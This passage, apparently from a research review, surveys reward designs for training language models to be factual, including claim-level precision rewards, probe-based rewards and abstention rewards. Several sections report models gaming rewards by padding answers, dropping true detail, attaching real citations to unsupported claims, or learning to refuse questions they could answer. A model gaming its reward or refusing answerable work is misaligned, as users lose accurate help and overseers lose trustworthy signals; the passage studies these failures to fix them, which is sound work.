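
A third option is a learned reward model. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked a base model's claims against Wikipedia in advance and trained a small model to predict the verdicts, so no searches are necessary during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues, whose experiments showed how fine-tuned models guess on unfamiliar questions, found that reward models also guess on unfamiliar claims, and a guess that is too high rewards a fabrication. They trained cautious reward models on data in which unfamiliar claims mostly have low scores, so that the guesses are low too. Language models trained with these made fewer false claims in biographies and plot summaries than those trained with an ordinary reward model. Lin and colleagues observe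 that the approach teaches a model to abstain or give less detail on unfamiliar subjects.

The fourth kind of checker is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained probes to predict the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. Probes and learned reward models take little compute to run because the document checks they imitate have already been done, but they also reproduce the mistakes in those checks.

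### What precision pays for

Suppose a model can write either of two biographies. One makes 15 true claims and 5 false ones, a precision of 75%. The other makes 7 true claims and 1 false one, a precision of 87.5%. A precision reward favors the shorter biography, which has 4 fewer false claims but also less than half as many true ones.

Which answer is better depends on how much harm a false claim does. If each true claim adds 1 point and each false claim subtracts *L*, the longer answer scores 15 − 5*L* and the shorter one 7 − *L*, so the longer answer scores higher when *L* is below 2. This matches the earlier threshold for answering, *L*/(1 + *L*), because two-thirds of the 12 extra claims are true and the threshold equals two-thirds when *L* is 2.

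Adding a claim that has probability *q* of being true raises expected precision only if *q* is above the precision of the answer so far, so the threshold changes as the answer grows. After 7 true claims and 1 false one, the next claim must be more than 87.5% likely to be true to raise it. If the answer so far is a single fact that is certain, adding any doubtful claim lowers expected precision. A model can therefore raise its reward both by dropping doubtful claims and by adding safe ones.

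Other scoring rules rank the two biographies differently:

| Scoring rule | 15 true, 5 false | 7 true, 1 false |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| True claims minus false claims | 10 | 6 |
| F1 with a target of 20 true claims | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of true claims divided by a target and capped at 1. If the target were 8 instead of 20, the shorter biography would score higher, at 0.875 against 0.857.

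### Preference pairs, with and without lost detail

In 2024, Tian and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on biographies and medical questions. For Llama-1, the average biography changed as follows:

| | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 13.5 | 6.5 | 69.6% |
| Pairs from Wikipedia checks | 14.5 | 3.7 | 81.2% |
| Pairs from self-consistency | 9.7 | 2.4 | 81.9% |

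The self-consistency check gave slightly higher precision, but it reduced the number of true claims by 28%, while the Wikipedia check increased it. The Wikipedia check worked even better with Llama-2, raising true claims per biography from 13.5 to 19.3 and cutting false ones from 6.5 to 2.8. The gain was smaller for Llama-2-Chat, which had already gone through RLHF. It made 1.9 fewer false claims per biography, but also 1.4 fewer true ones.

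Tian and colleagues also paid people to check 25 answers per model. The human checkers rated the biographies 58% accurate before training and 85% after, so the improvement wasn't just an artifact of the automatic checker. On medical questions, though, they found a smaller gain than FActScore did, 18 percentage points rather than 27.

Lin and colleagues wanted to improve factuality without undoing the helpfulness training that had added false claims to their model's answers. Their method, also called FLAME, first has a model sort instructions by whether they call for facts. For those that do, it replaces the human-written example answers with answers from the base model, so the examples no longer contain facts the model lacks. For other requests, such as stories, it keeps the human answers. In the DPO stage, it adds factuality pairs to the helpfulness pairs. Each factuality pair matches the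 most precise of several model answers with the least precise, and they discarded pairs that differed too much in helpfulness.

Compared with standard training of Llama-2 70B, the remedy raised true claims per biography from 24.6 to 25.9 and cut false ones from 35.0 to 28.5. It also reduced false claims on both sets of general factual requests without losing true ones. Its biographies still contained slightly more false claims than those of the model before any preference training (26.8). Training the standard fine-tuned model on factuality pairs alone cut false claims to 23.9, but true claims fell to 19.8, and an automatic judge preferred the standard model's answers on general instructions.

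*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reran the experiment and found a smaller factual gain, with precision on biographies rising 2.6 points instead of the published 5.6. The method won only 38% of helpfulness comparisons against standard training, down from the published 51%. The original reward models were not released, so the rerun used others, which may explain part of the difference.

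A preference pair doesn't identify which sentence was false. RLFH, a reinforcement learning method from 2024, assigns the verdict on each claim to the words that expressed it, along with a score for how informative the claim is. FactAlign, from the same year, labels individual sentences as well as whole answers. In the independent rerun, FactAlign's released model made 12.0 false claims per answer, against 14.7 for the model it started from, and its true claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. Applying the method to a smaller model, without the original's general-purpose data, made F1 worse. The published ablation also shows no gain without that data, so sentence-level feedback alone doesn't explain the improvement.

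### Meta's reward and the problem of padding

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed a reward for reinforcement learning that allows for the ways a model might exploit precision:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ ln(1 + *F*) + μ*W*.

Here *F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the number of all claims, and *W* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the starting model's answer and 0 otherwise. The added 1 in the first term prevents division by zero, but it also favors detailed answers. An answer consisting of one supported claim scores 0.5 on this term, while one consisting of fifty supported claims scores 0.98. For the two biographies above, the first term is 0.71 for the longer and 0.78 for the shorter, and λ would have to exceed about 0.09 to reverse the order.

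Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to reason before answering, first on 3,000 of its own best answers and then with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 synthetic questions. The table shows how each part of the reward affected the averages over six tests. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | True claims | False claims | Precision | Preferred |
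|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | – |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision but the least useful answers, because the model padded them with general facts. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, offered to say more about immigration law, and then listed many correct facts about it. Counting true claims doesn't catch this padding, because the padding is true. Adding the relevance term reduced precision only slightly and made GPT-4o slightly prefer the trained model, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose this version as their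 main model. It made half as many false claims as the original model and more true ones.

The independent rerun found little change, but it used only about a tenth of the published training, so it doesn't refute the published result. In the rerun, training also made the model abstain much less on short questions, which raised the share of SimpleQA questions it answered wrongly from about 15% to 53%. Nearly all of this increase came from the initial imitation stage, and none of the six long-form tests would have detected it.

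### One verdict for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) check the whole answer at once instead of splitting it into claims. Their checker compares the answer with retrieved web passages and gives a reward of 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This is two to four times faster than using VeriScore.

They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. The strength of the push towards or away from an answer is

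(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If one answer out of eight is free of contradictions, it gets a value of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight contain a contradiction, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

For Qwen3-8B, the binary reward cut the average share of false claims on two long-form tests from 62% to 38%. A VeriScore precision reward lowered it to 41% and DPO to 53%, while a reward for general quality raised it to 65%. On biographies, the binary reward reduced the number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Almost all of that drop was in false claims, which fell from about 21 to 5, while true claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

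The binary reward also left the model's score on AlpacaEval, an automatic test of general helpfulness, almost unchanged at 54, while the VeriScore reward lowered it from 55 to 42. Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute the drop to the use of a graded score. But their VeriScore baseline apparently lacked the relevance term, and Meta's own precision-only model also produced less helpful answers. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a binary reward beats Meta's full one. (*Only Say What You Know* (2026) later used both approaches as baselines.)

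On its own, a binary reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims is free of errors 36% of the time and one with 8 claims 66% of the time, while an answer with no claims always passes. Chen, Asai and colleagues prevented the model from collapsing into such answers with a KL penalty like InstructGPT's. When they weakened the penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any general skill dropped by more than 10%. These two restraints, as well as the reward, therefore did much to keep the answers detailed.

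### Paying for facts the model already has

Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu reward coverage directly. For each question, they sample eight answers from the base model, extract the claims and keep the ones that Wikipedia supports. After removing duplicates and unimportant items, they have a checklist of true facts that the model can produce. During training, an answer earns credit for

- the share of the checklist that it states correctly;
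- its accuracy on the checklist items it mentions;
- the average score that the learned reward model gives to its claims.

If a checklist had 20 facts and included every true claim in the two example biographies, the longer biography would score 0.75 for coverage and the shorter one 0.35. The checklist's source also avoids the problem Schulman described, since it doesn't reward a model for stating facts it never learned. However, the learned reward model trains only on claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. Wikipedia can't settle many invented details, so the reward model has no examples of them.

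Across Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the method achieved the best balance of precision and recall of the methods tested. Rewards based on FActScore alone consistently raised precision but lowered recall.

### Rewards read from inside the model

Goodfire's method trains a model to repair its own answers. One probe finds factual claims in the text, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination. When the second probe flags a claim, the model can maintain it, correct it or retract it. Two further probes grade the corrections and retractions, and the reward combines those grades with a judge's scores for legibility and staying on topic. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B-IT this way on questions from fields such as law, history and medicine.

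Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Otherwise, the model being trained might have learned to change its internal activity so that the probes no longer worked, without changing what it wrote. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also freezes its internal-signal critic during training. A model can still learn to write text that fools a frozen probe, but Prasad and colleagues found that their probes remained accurate enough after training to choose the best of 32 candidate repairs.

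Goodfire's post *Features as Rewards* breaks down the main result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations. About 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting repairs into the answer as the model wrote it, which kept later claims from building on an error. The remaining 13 or so came from the repairs themselves. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitoring and inserted repairs, already had a reduction of around 31%. Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model is in use, and a developer who released only the trained model would get about a sixth of it. The breakdown doesn't measure how many true claims the model retracted.

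Training with this method took about 360 steps and cost roughly $2,500. Goodfire estimates that the same money would have paid for only three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

### Avoiding errors by saying less

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen without a KL penalty. They gave long answers a reward of 1 only if reference documents supported every claim, and subtracted up to 0.2 each for poor formatting and for giving little information. They trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B.

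The share of correct claims rose on every long-form test, but the answers became much shorter. Multiplying the published accuracy by the number of claims gives the following averages for Qwen3-4B:

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| LongFact (detailed general questions) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Biographies | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |

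On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, training was clearly worthwhile. On the other two tests, most claims were already correct, and the model lost about three true claims for every false one it removed. The gain in true claims on biographies also depended on the reward and the model. A second version of the reward, which ignored the model's reasoning, reduced true claims on biographies to 2.7, and MiMo lost true claims on all three tests.

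Wang and colleagues also report the share of answers in which every claim is correct. This share rose from 5% to 44% for Qwen3-4B's biographies, but refusals count as correct, and the trained models refused about 30% of the biography questions.

The penalty for giving little information was too small to prevent the loss. A full answer could earn at most 0.2 more reward than a minimal one by avoiding the penalty, so its expected reward was higher only if its chance of being flawless was less than 20 percentage points lower. In the earlier example, where each claim is 95% likely to be true, going from 8 claims to 20 lowers that chance by about 30 points.

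Wang and colleagues tried two other countermeasures. The first gave a bonus when a language model judged the new answer more informative than the original model's answer. This hardly increased the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many hallucinations, even though it was instructed to ignore accuracy. The second gave a bonus based on the number of claims relative to the original answer. It made answers longer late in training but produced the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three tests. The bonus counted false claims as well as true ones, so a model that was already likely to fail the accuracy test could still earn the bonus by adding any claim. A bonus for supported claims only, like Meta's detail term, would avoid that flaw but still reward padding.

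Most of the studies report enough to detect this kind of loss. Tian, Lin, Wang and Meta's researchers all publish counts or the figures needed to calculate them, and Baidu's researchers report recall. Chen, Asai and colleagues count true claims for biographies, but for their other long-form test they report only the share of claims that are false, which measures precision. Goodfire's hallucination figures don't include true claims.

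### When the checker is wrong

Two researchers from the independent rerun labeled 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a checker with those rates accepted 12 of an answer's 20 claims, the measured precision would be 60%, although about 14 of the claims, or 72%, would be supported. A model trained with such a checker loses reward for true claims that are hard to confirm, which further encourages it to leave out detail.

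The choice of evidence can matter more than the training method. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for models that gave long answers, and their ranking changed. VeriScore also counts true claims toward precision when they are irrelevant to the question. Removing those claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general requests, for both the untrained and trained models.

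A checker that looks only for contradictions tends to let unsupported claims through. If a model invents a minor award for an obscure scientist, probably no web page contradicts it, so the claim passes. Chen, Asai and colleagues chose this rule partly because it doesn't penalize a true answer when the search fails to find support.

A reward that checks only whether a cited paper exists, as the test by Ravichander and colleagues did, is easy to cheat. Suppose a model writes that a drug halves the risk of stroke and cites a real trial of the drug that measured only blood pressure. A lookup finds the title, authors and year, so the citation earns full credit. Training on that reward would discourage invented references but encourage real references attached to claims they don't support, which are harder to expose because a reader has to open the paper. To remove the incentive, the checker has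 to find the relevant passage and test whether it supports the claim. Checking the trial's text only for contradictions could miss the problem, since a paper on blood pressure may not mention strokes.

Such flaws may help explain why the published gains have been hard to repeat. In the independent rerun, researchers trained one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five factuality methods, including FLAME's, FactAlign's and Meta's. None substantially outperformed the original model on two tests of short answers and two of long ones. The largest credible gain was 0.017 in F1, for Meta's reward on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed. The researchers trained each method only once, updated a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and used less training than the original studies, so their results are better evidence that the gains depend on details of the setup than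 that the methods can't work.

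## Rewards that make admitting ignorance pay

It is easy to give "I don't know" its own score on short questions, because each reply is right, wrong or an abstention, whereas a long answer mixes true and false claims. But the usual reward for reasoning, like ordinary exam marking, scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this reward affects refusals by training four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it did so for 8%, and the other three models did so for 1% or less. Refusals were already uncommon before training.

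Shi and colleagues then used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of the training problems unanswerable, for example by deleting a number that the solution needs. On those problems, the model earned the point only if it refused to answer. The table shows the results of replacing 10% of the training problems this way.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused unanswerable word problems | 1% → 81% | 8% → 85% | 0% → 79% |
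| Refused unanswerable factual questions | 1% → 94% | 9% → 99% | 1% → 70% |
| Solved school problems (GSM8K) | 90% → 88% | 90% → 85% | 83% → 79% |
| Solved competition problems (AMC 2023) | 55% → 47% | 57% → 50% | 15% → 12% |

The fourth model, with 1.5 billion parameters, still refused only 4% of the word problems and didn't learn to refuse them until the share reached 30%. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on solvable problems more. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on these problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

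The jump on factual questions is weaker evidence than it looks. Those questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", were all unanswerable, while the answerable test questions were all mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse everything except mathematics would have scored just as well. The models also earned no reward for abstaining on solvable problems that were too hard for them. The reward taught them to spot defective questions, which is useful but different from recognising the limits of their own knowledge.

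### A third score for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) score a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. They compare this with a two-level reward that gives −1 to both abstentions and wrong answers.

If a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts, answering earns an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 under either reward. Abstaining earns −1 under the two-level reward, so the model should guess. Under the three-level reward, abstaining earns 0, so the model should abstain.

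TruthRL trains with GRPO, so the push on each sample depends on the rest of its group. Suppose that in a group of ten samples, five are abstentions, two are correct and three are wrong. The pushes are then:

| | Each correct answer | Each abstention | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level reward | +2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Three-level reward | +1.57 | +0.14 | −1.29 |

Under the two-level reward, the pushes on the five answers add up to +2.5 and those on the five abstentions to −2.5, so the model will answer more often. Under the three-level reward, the totals are about −0.7 and +0.7, so the model will abstain more often. Because a correct answer gets the strongest upward push in both cases, training might raise the model's chance of success above 50% before it stops answering. Much of the later research is about whether this happens.

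### How many correct answers TruthRL gave up

Wei, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three datasets not used in training. Questions in NaturalQuestions need a single fact, while those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several. The table gives Llama's averages over all four datasets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Each cell lists the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

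| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 38 / 54 / 8 | 32 / 53 / 15 |
| Imitating reference answers | 41 / 59 / 0 | 25 / 75 / 0 |
| Imitating its own successful answers (RFT) | 38 / 54 / 9 | 32 / 57 / 12 |
| Imitating "I don't know" on questions it failed (R-Tuning) | 40 / 49 / 11 | 20 / 34 / 47 |
| RLHF | 43 / 50 / 8 | 21 / 58 / 22 |
| RLKF, an earlier method for refusing unknown questions | 37 / 35 / 28 | 25 / 35 / 40 |
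| Two-level reward | 52 / 48 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| Three-level reward (TruthRL) | 44 / 19 / 37 | 31 / 21 / 49 |

When given documents, TruthRL gave more correct answers than the untrained model and about a third as many wrong ones. The model trained with the two-level reward is a stricter comparison, because it indicates what the model could have learned to answer. Compared with that model, TruthRL gave 8 fewer correct answers and 29 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. If the two-level model had refused as often as TruthRL, but at random, it would have given about 33 correct and 30 wrong answers. Most of the fall in fabrication is therefore real, and it carried over to the three new datasets.

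The drop in correct answers was larger where the model knew little. Without documents, Qwen abstained on 91% of MuSiQue questions, and its share of correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. In a test on Llama-3.3-70B, the share of correct answers stayed at about 51%, while wrong answers fell from 29% to 21%.

TruthRL abstained on 84.5% of the CRAG questions that almost none of the methods got right, and answered the rest wrongly. Wei, Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model recognises the limits of its knowledge, but a model that relied on surface cues of difficulty would behave the same way.

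GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, offers better evidence. Before this training, Llama solved 83% of them. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it refused 91% and solved 2%, so the caution it had learned had little to do with its ability. The TruthRL model refused 3% and solved 85%, so it was not simply refusing unfamiliar kinds of questions. A more direct test would check whether a model's refusals match its own errors better than they match the errors of another model that knows different things.

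### Changing the reward for abstaining

If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention *A*, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being correct is above (1 + *A*)/2. Wei, Yang and colleagues tried three values of *A* on CRAG. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (January 2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues tried four on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, with "I don't know" added as a fifth option. The cells again show the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

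| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | Qwen-3-4B, MedMCQA | Granite-3.3-2B, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58 / 27 / 15 | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | – | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 57 / 19 / 24 | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | – | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 51 / 16 / 34 | – | – |

Llama's results roughly matched the arithmetic. When the reward for abstaining rose from 0 to 0.5, Llama answered about 10 fewer questions per hundred. About 63% of the dropped answers had been correct, which is between the old threshold of 50% and the new one of 75%. Wei, Yang and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward is best, but their main score uses the same weights as that reward. If each abstention counted for half a point, the model trained with *A* = 0.5 would score higher.

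Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the abstention reward rose by 0.55. Its starting accuracy may explain this. Granite got 46.8% of the questions right when it had to answer them all, so answering everything earned an average of −0.06, which is more than an abstention reward of −0.25 but less than one of 0. Qwen started at 67.5%, which earns an average of 0.35, more than any abstention reward in the table. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so the smaller differences are unreliable, but a jump from 7% to 78% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

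Jha and colleagues found the opposite failure on open-ended mathematics. Granite originally answered "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. They therefore fine-tuned Granite before reinforcement learning on examples with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". The final model was right on 35% of problems and wrong on 26%. They compare this with the untrained model, which was right on 46% and wrong on 54%. But reinforcement learning alone had produced a model that was right on 66% and wrong on 34%. Compared with that model, the abstaining one gave 31 fewer correct answers and 8 fewer wrong answers per hundred problems.

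### When every sample is an abstention

If all the samples in a GRPO group are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, even one it could easily have answered. The closer a model gets to always abstaining, the harder this is to reverse. If a model answers 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain at least one answer.

When Wei, Yang and colleagues trained TruthRL with a simple rule-based checker instead of a language model to grade answers, the model abstained on 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their wording makes answering look riskier than it is.

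In August 2026, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, worked out when such a collapse should happen. They study rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −*L* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and identify three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model decides whether to answer through parameters that many questions share, so discouraging answers to hard questions also discourages answers to easy ones.
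- Abstaining is an action that the model can choose during training.

If a model answers with probability *a*, the reward's effect on its tendency to answer is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*). This is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Che and colleagues prove that a KL penalty like InstructGPT's, which is meant to pull the model back towards its starting behaviour, has an effect that contains the same factor and fades just as fast. The penalty for never answering is also small. If the starting model answers 88% of the time, a model that never answers has a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which at InstructGPT's β of 0.02 takes only 0.04 points off the reward.

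The problem doesn't show up in the average reward. With *L* = 1, a model that answers every question and gets 30% right averages −0.4. As it stops answering, the average rises to zero, which looks like steady improvement.

GRPO adds a further distortion because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When only one sample in a group of eight is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty *L*. A developer who sets *L* = 9 to get answers only above 90% confidence therefore gets a threshold of 50% on such groups.

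Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using easy and hard sets of short factual questions. They restricted the first position of each reply to a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 easy questions held out from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it was still right 94 to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. All three repeats gave the same result. Refusal had therefore spread from questions the model couldn't answer to ones it could, and fabrication fell only because the model had stopped answering.

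A single run with the 7B version collapsed just as quickly and gave no answers for about 6,000 steps before it began to recover. By the end, the median was back at 1.0, but the average was only 0.65 because the model still left many easy questions unanswered.

The researchers made these experiments deliberately harsh by choosing a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points. TruthRL used *L* = 1, and untrained Llama with documents got slightly more CRAG questions right than wrong, so that setup probably didn't meet the first condition. Granite met the condition only at the two reward settings where it collapsed. Much stronger models would meet it too if the training questions were harder. Che and colleagues point out that at least 33 models scored below zero in the AA-Omniscience benchmark results of late 2025.

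### Rewards that follow the model's ability

A fixed abstention reward treats every question alike and stays the same while the model improves. Three designs from 2026 adjust it.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) first trained models with TruthRL's reward on NaturalQuestions without documents. Before this training, Llama was wrong more often than right. Early in training, groups that mixed wrong answers with abstentions therefore far outnumbered groups that mixed correct answers with abstentions, so the model learned to abstain before it learned to answer. With the smallest batch size, it soon abstained on every question.

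Their own reward depends on whether any sample in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct answers earn +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers −1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to try answering. In the second, all questions use the new reward. The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and abstained responses on NaturalQuestions.

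| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56 / 44 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| TruthRL's reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

KARL preserves more correct answers than TruthRL's reward but allows more wrong ones, partly because it sets a much lower threshold for answering. With eight samples per group, a question that the model gets right 40% of the time will produce at least one correct answer in 98% of groups. KARL punishes abstention in those groups, whereas TruthRL's reward favours it. Even when the model has only a 10% chance of success, KARL punishes abstention in 57% of groups.

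Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that ranks KARL first for both models. Under a simpler score, which adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, KARL leads for Llama, 26 to 23, but trails for Qwen, 2 to 7. Its results on new subjects are more impressive. On biomedical questions, the untrained Llama was right 56% of the time and wrong 44%. KARL cut wrong answers to 10% and raised correct ones slightly, to 58%, while TruthRL's reward gave 4% wrong and only 39% correct.

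The first stage needs its mixture of rewards. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward there, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage couldn't reverse this because none of the samples included an abstention. A model can also get stuck abstaining on every question.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps TruthRL's reward but adjusts the push on abstentions afterwards. It adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the push on each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. In the ten-sample example above, *p̂* is 0.4, so the push on an abstention rises from 0.14 to 0.34. If 80% of attempts were correct, it would fall by 0.6. The threshold stays at 50%, but the signal gets stronger on questions well above or below it. Pan and colleagues first tried changing the reward, but this also shifted the group average, which weakened the push on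 correct answers to hard questions.

The gains are too small to show that the adjustment works. On AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that models should or shouldn't answer, training Llama with TIAR rather than TruthRL's reward gave a higher F1 score for choosing when to abstain on 17 of 31 datasets. Average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with TruthRL's reward. Pan and colleagues ran each version once. When they set the strength of the adjustment to 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, accuracy on one set of questions about recent facts was 54%, 37%, 56% and 55%. This erratic pattern suggests that chance differences between runs could easily be larger than the improvement.

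A search agent, a model that looks up several pages before answering, is especially prone to abstaining because it can then skip the search. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, gave such an agent 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed 0.05 for abstaining. An ideal learner would answer whenever its chance of being right was above 5%. But the agent, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no prior training in search, abstained on 99.9% of questions. With no reward for abstaining, it answered 49% correctly.

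Their method, AWA-RL, first measures the model's success rate *p* on each training question. The basic reward for abstaining is

1 − max(*p*, 0.05)^γ,

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. At γ = 1, a question with a 40% success rate gives 0.6 for abstaining, so the agent does better by refusing. At γ = 0.2, it gives about 0.17, so the agent does better by trying. This lowers the threshold from 50% to roughly 25%. The method also reduces the reward when the agent refuses more often than these estimates predict, and raises it when the agent refuses less often. That works against collapse directly, because mass refusal lowers the value of refusing.

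The table shows averages over three sets of multi-step questions, for agents that had first learned to search from examples.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

AWA-RL avoided nearly 16 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost about 2 correct ones. The fixed reward avoided about the same number of errors but lost 6 correct answers. Of the three adaptive designs, AWA-RL avoided the most errors for each correct answer lost. But Zhang and colleagues tested only one 7B model, on the same three datasets that supplied its training questions, so the results don't show whether it can judge when to admit ignorance on other datasets.

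They also tried adding unanswerable questions, as Shi and colleagues had done. When these made up 30% of the training questions, the agent without prior search training refused 52% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47% to 31%. The agent that had learned from examples refused only 2%. The same share of unanswerable questions can therefore cause too many refusals or almost none, depending on the model's earlier training.

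### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model always answer but state how confident it is. A user or a program can then ignore answers whose stated confidence is lower than the task requires. For this to work, the model has to earn the most reward, on average, when it states its actual confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

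*R* = *y* − (*c* − *y*)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*q* − *q*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *q*)*c*² = *q*² − (*c* − *q*)².

The last term is zero only when *c* = *q*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. Its average reward is then *q*², which is largest for the answer most likely to be correct. For the question with a 40% chance of success, reporting 40% confidence gives an average reward of 0.16, while reporting 90% gives −0.09.

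Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, an answer given with an honest 40% confidence would average −0.24, and the model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which scores 0. The logarithmic score, another rule that rewards honest probabilities, fails even with a point added for correctness, because the honest 40% answer would still average about −0.27. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so one point for correctness is enough to remove the incentive to give a wrong answer deliberately.

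Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands.

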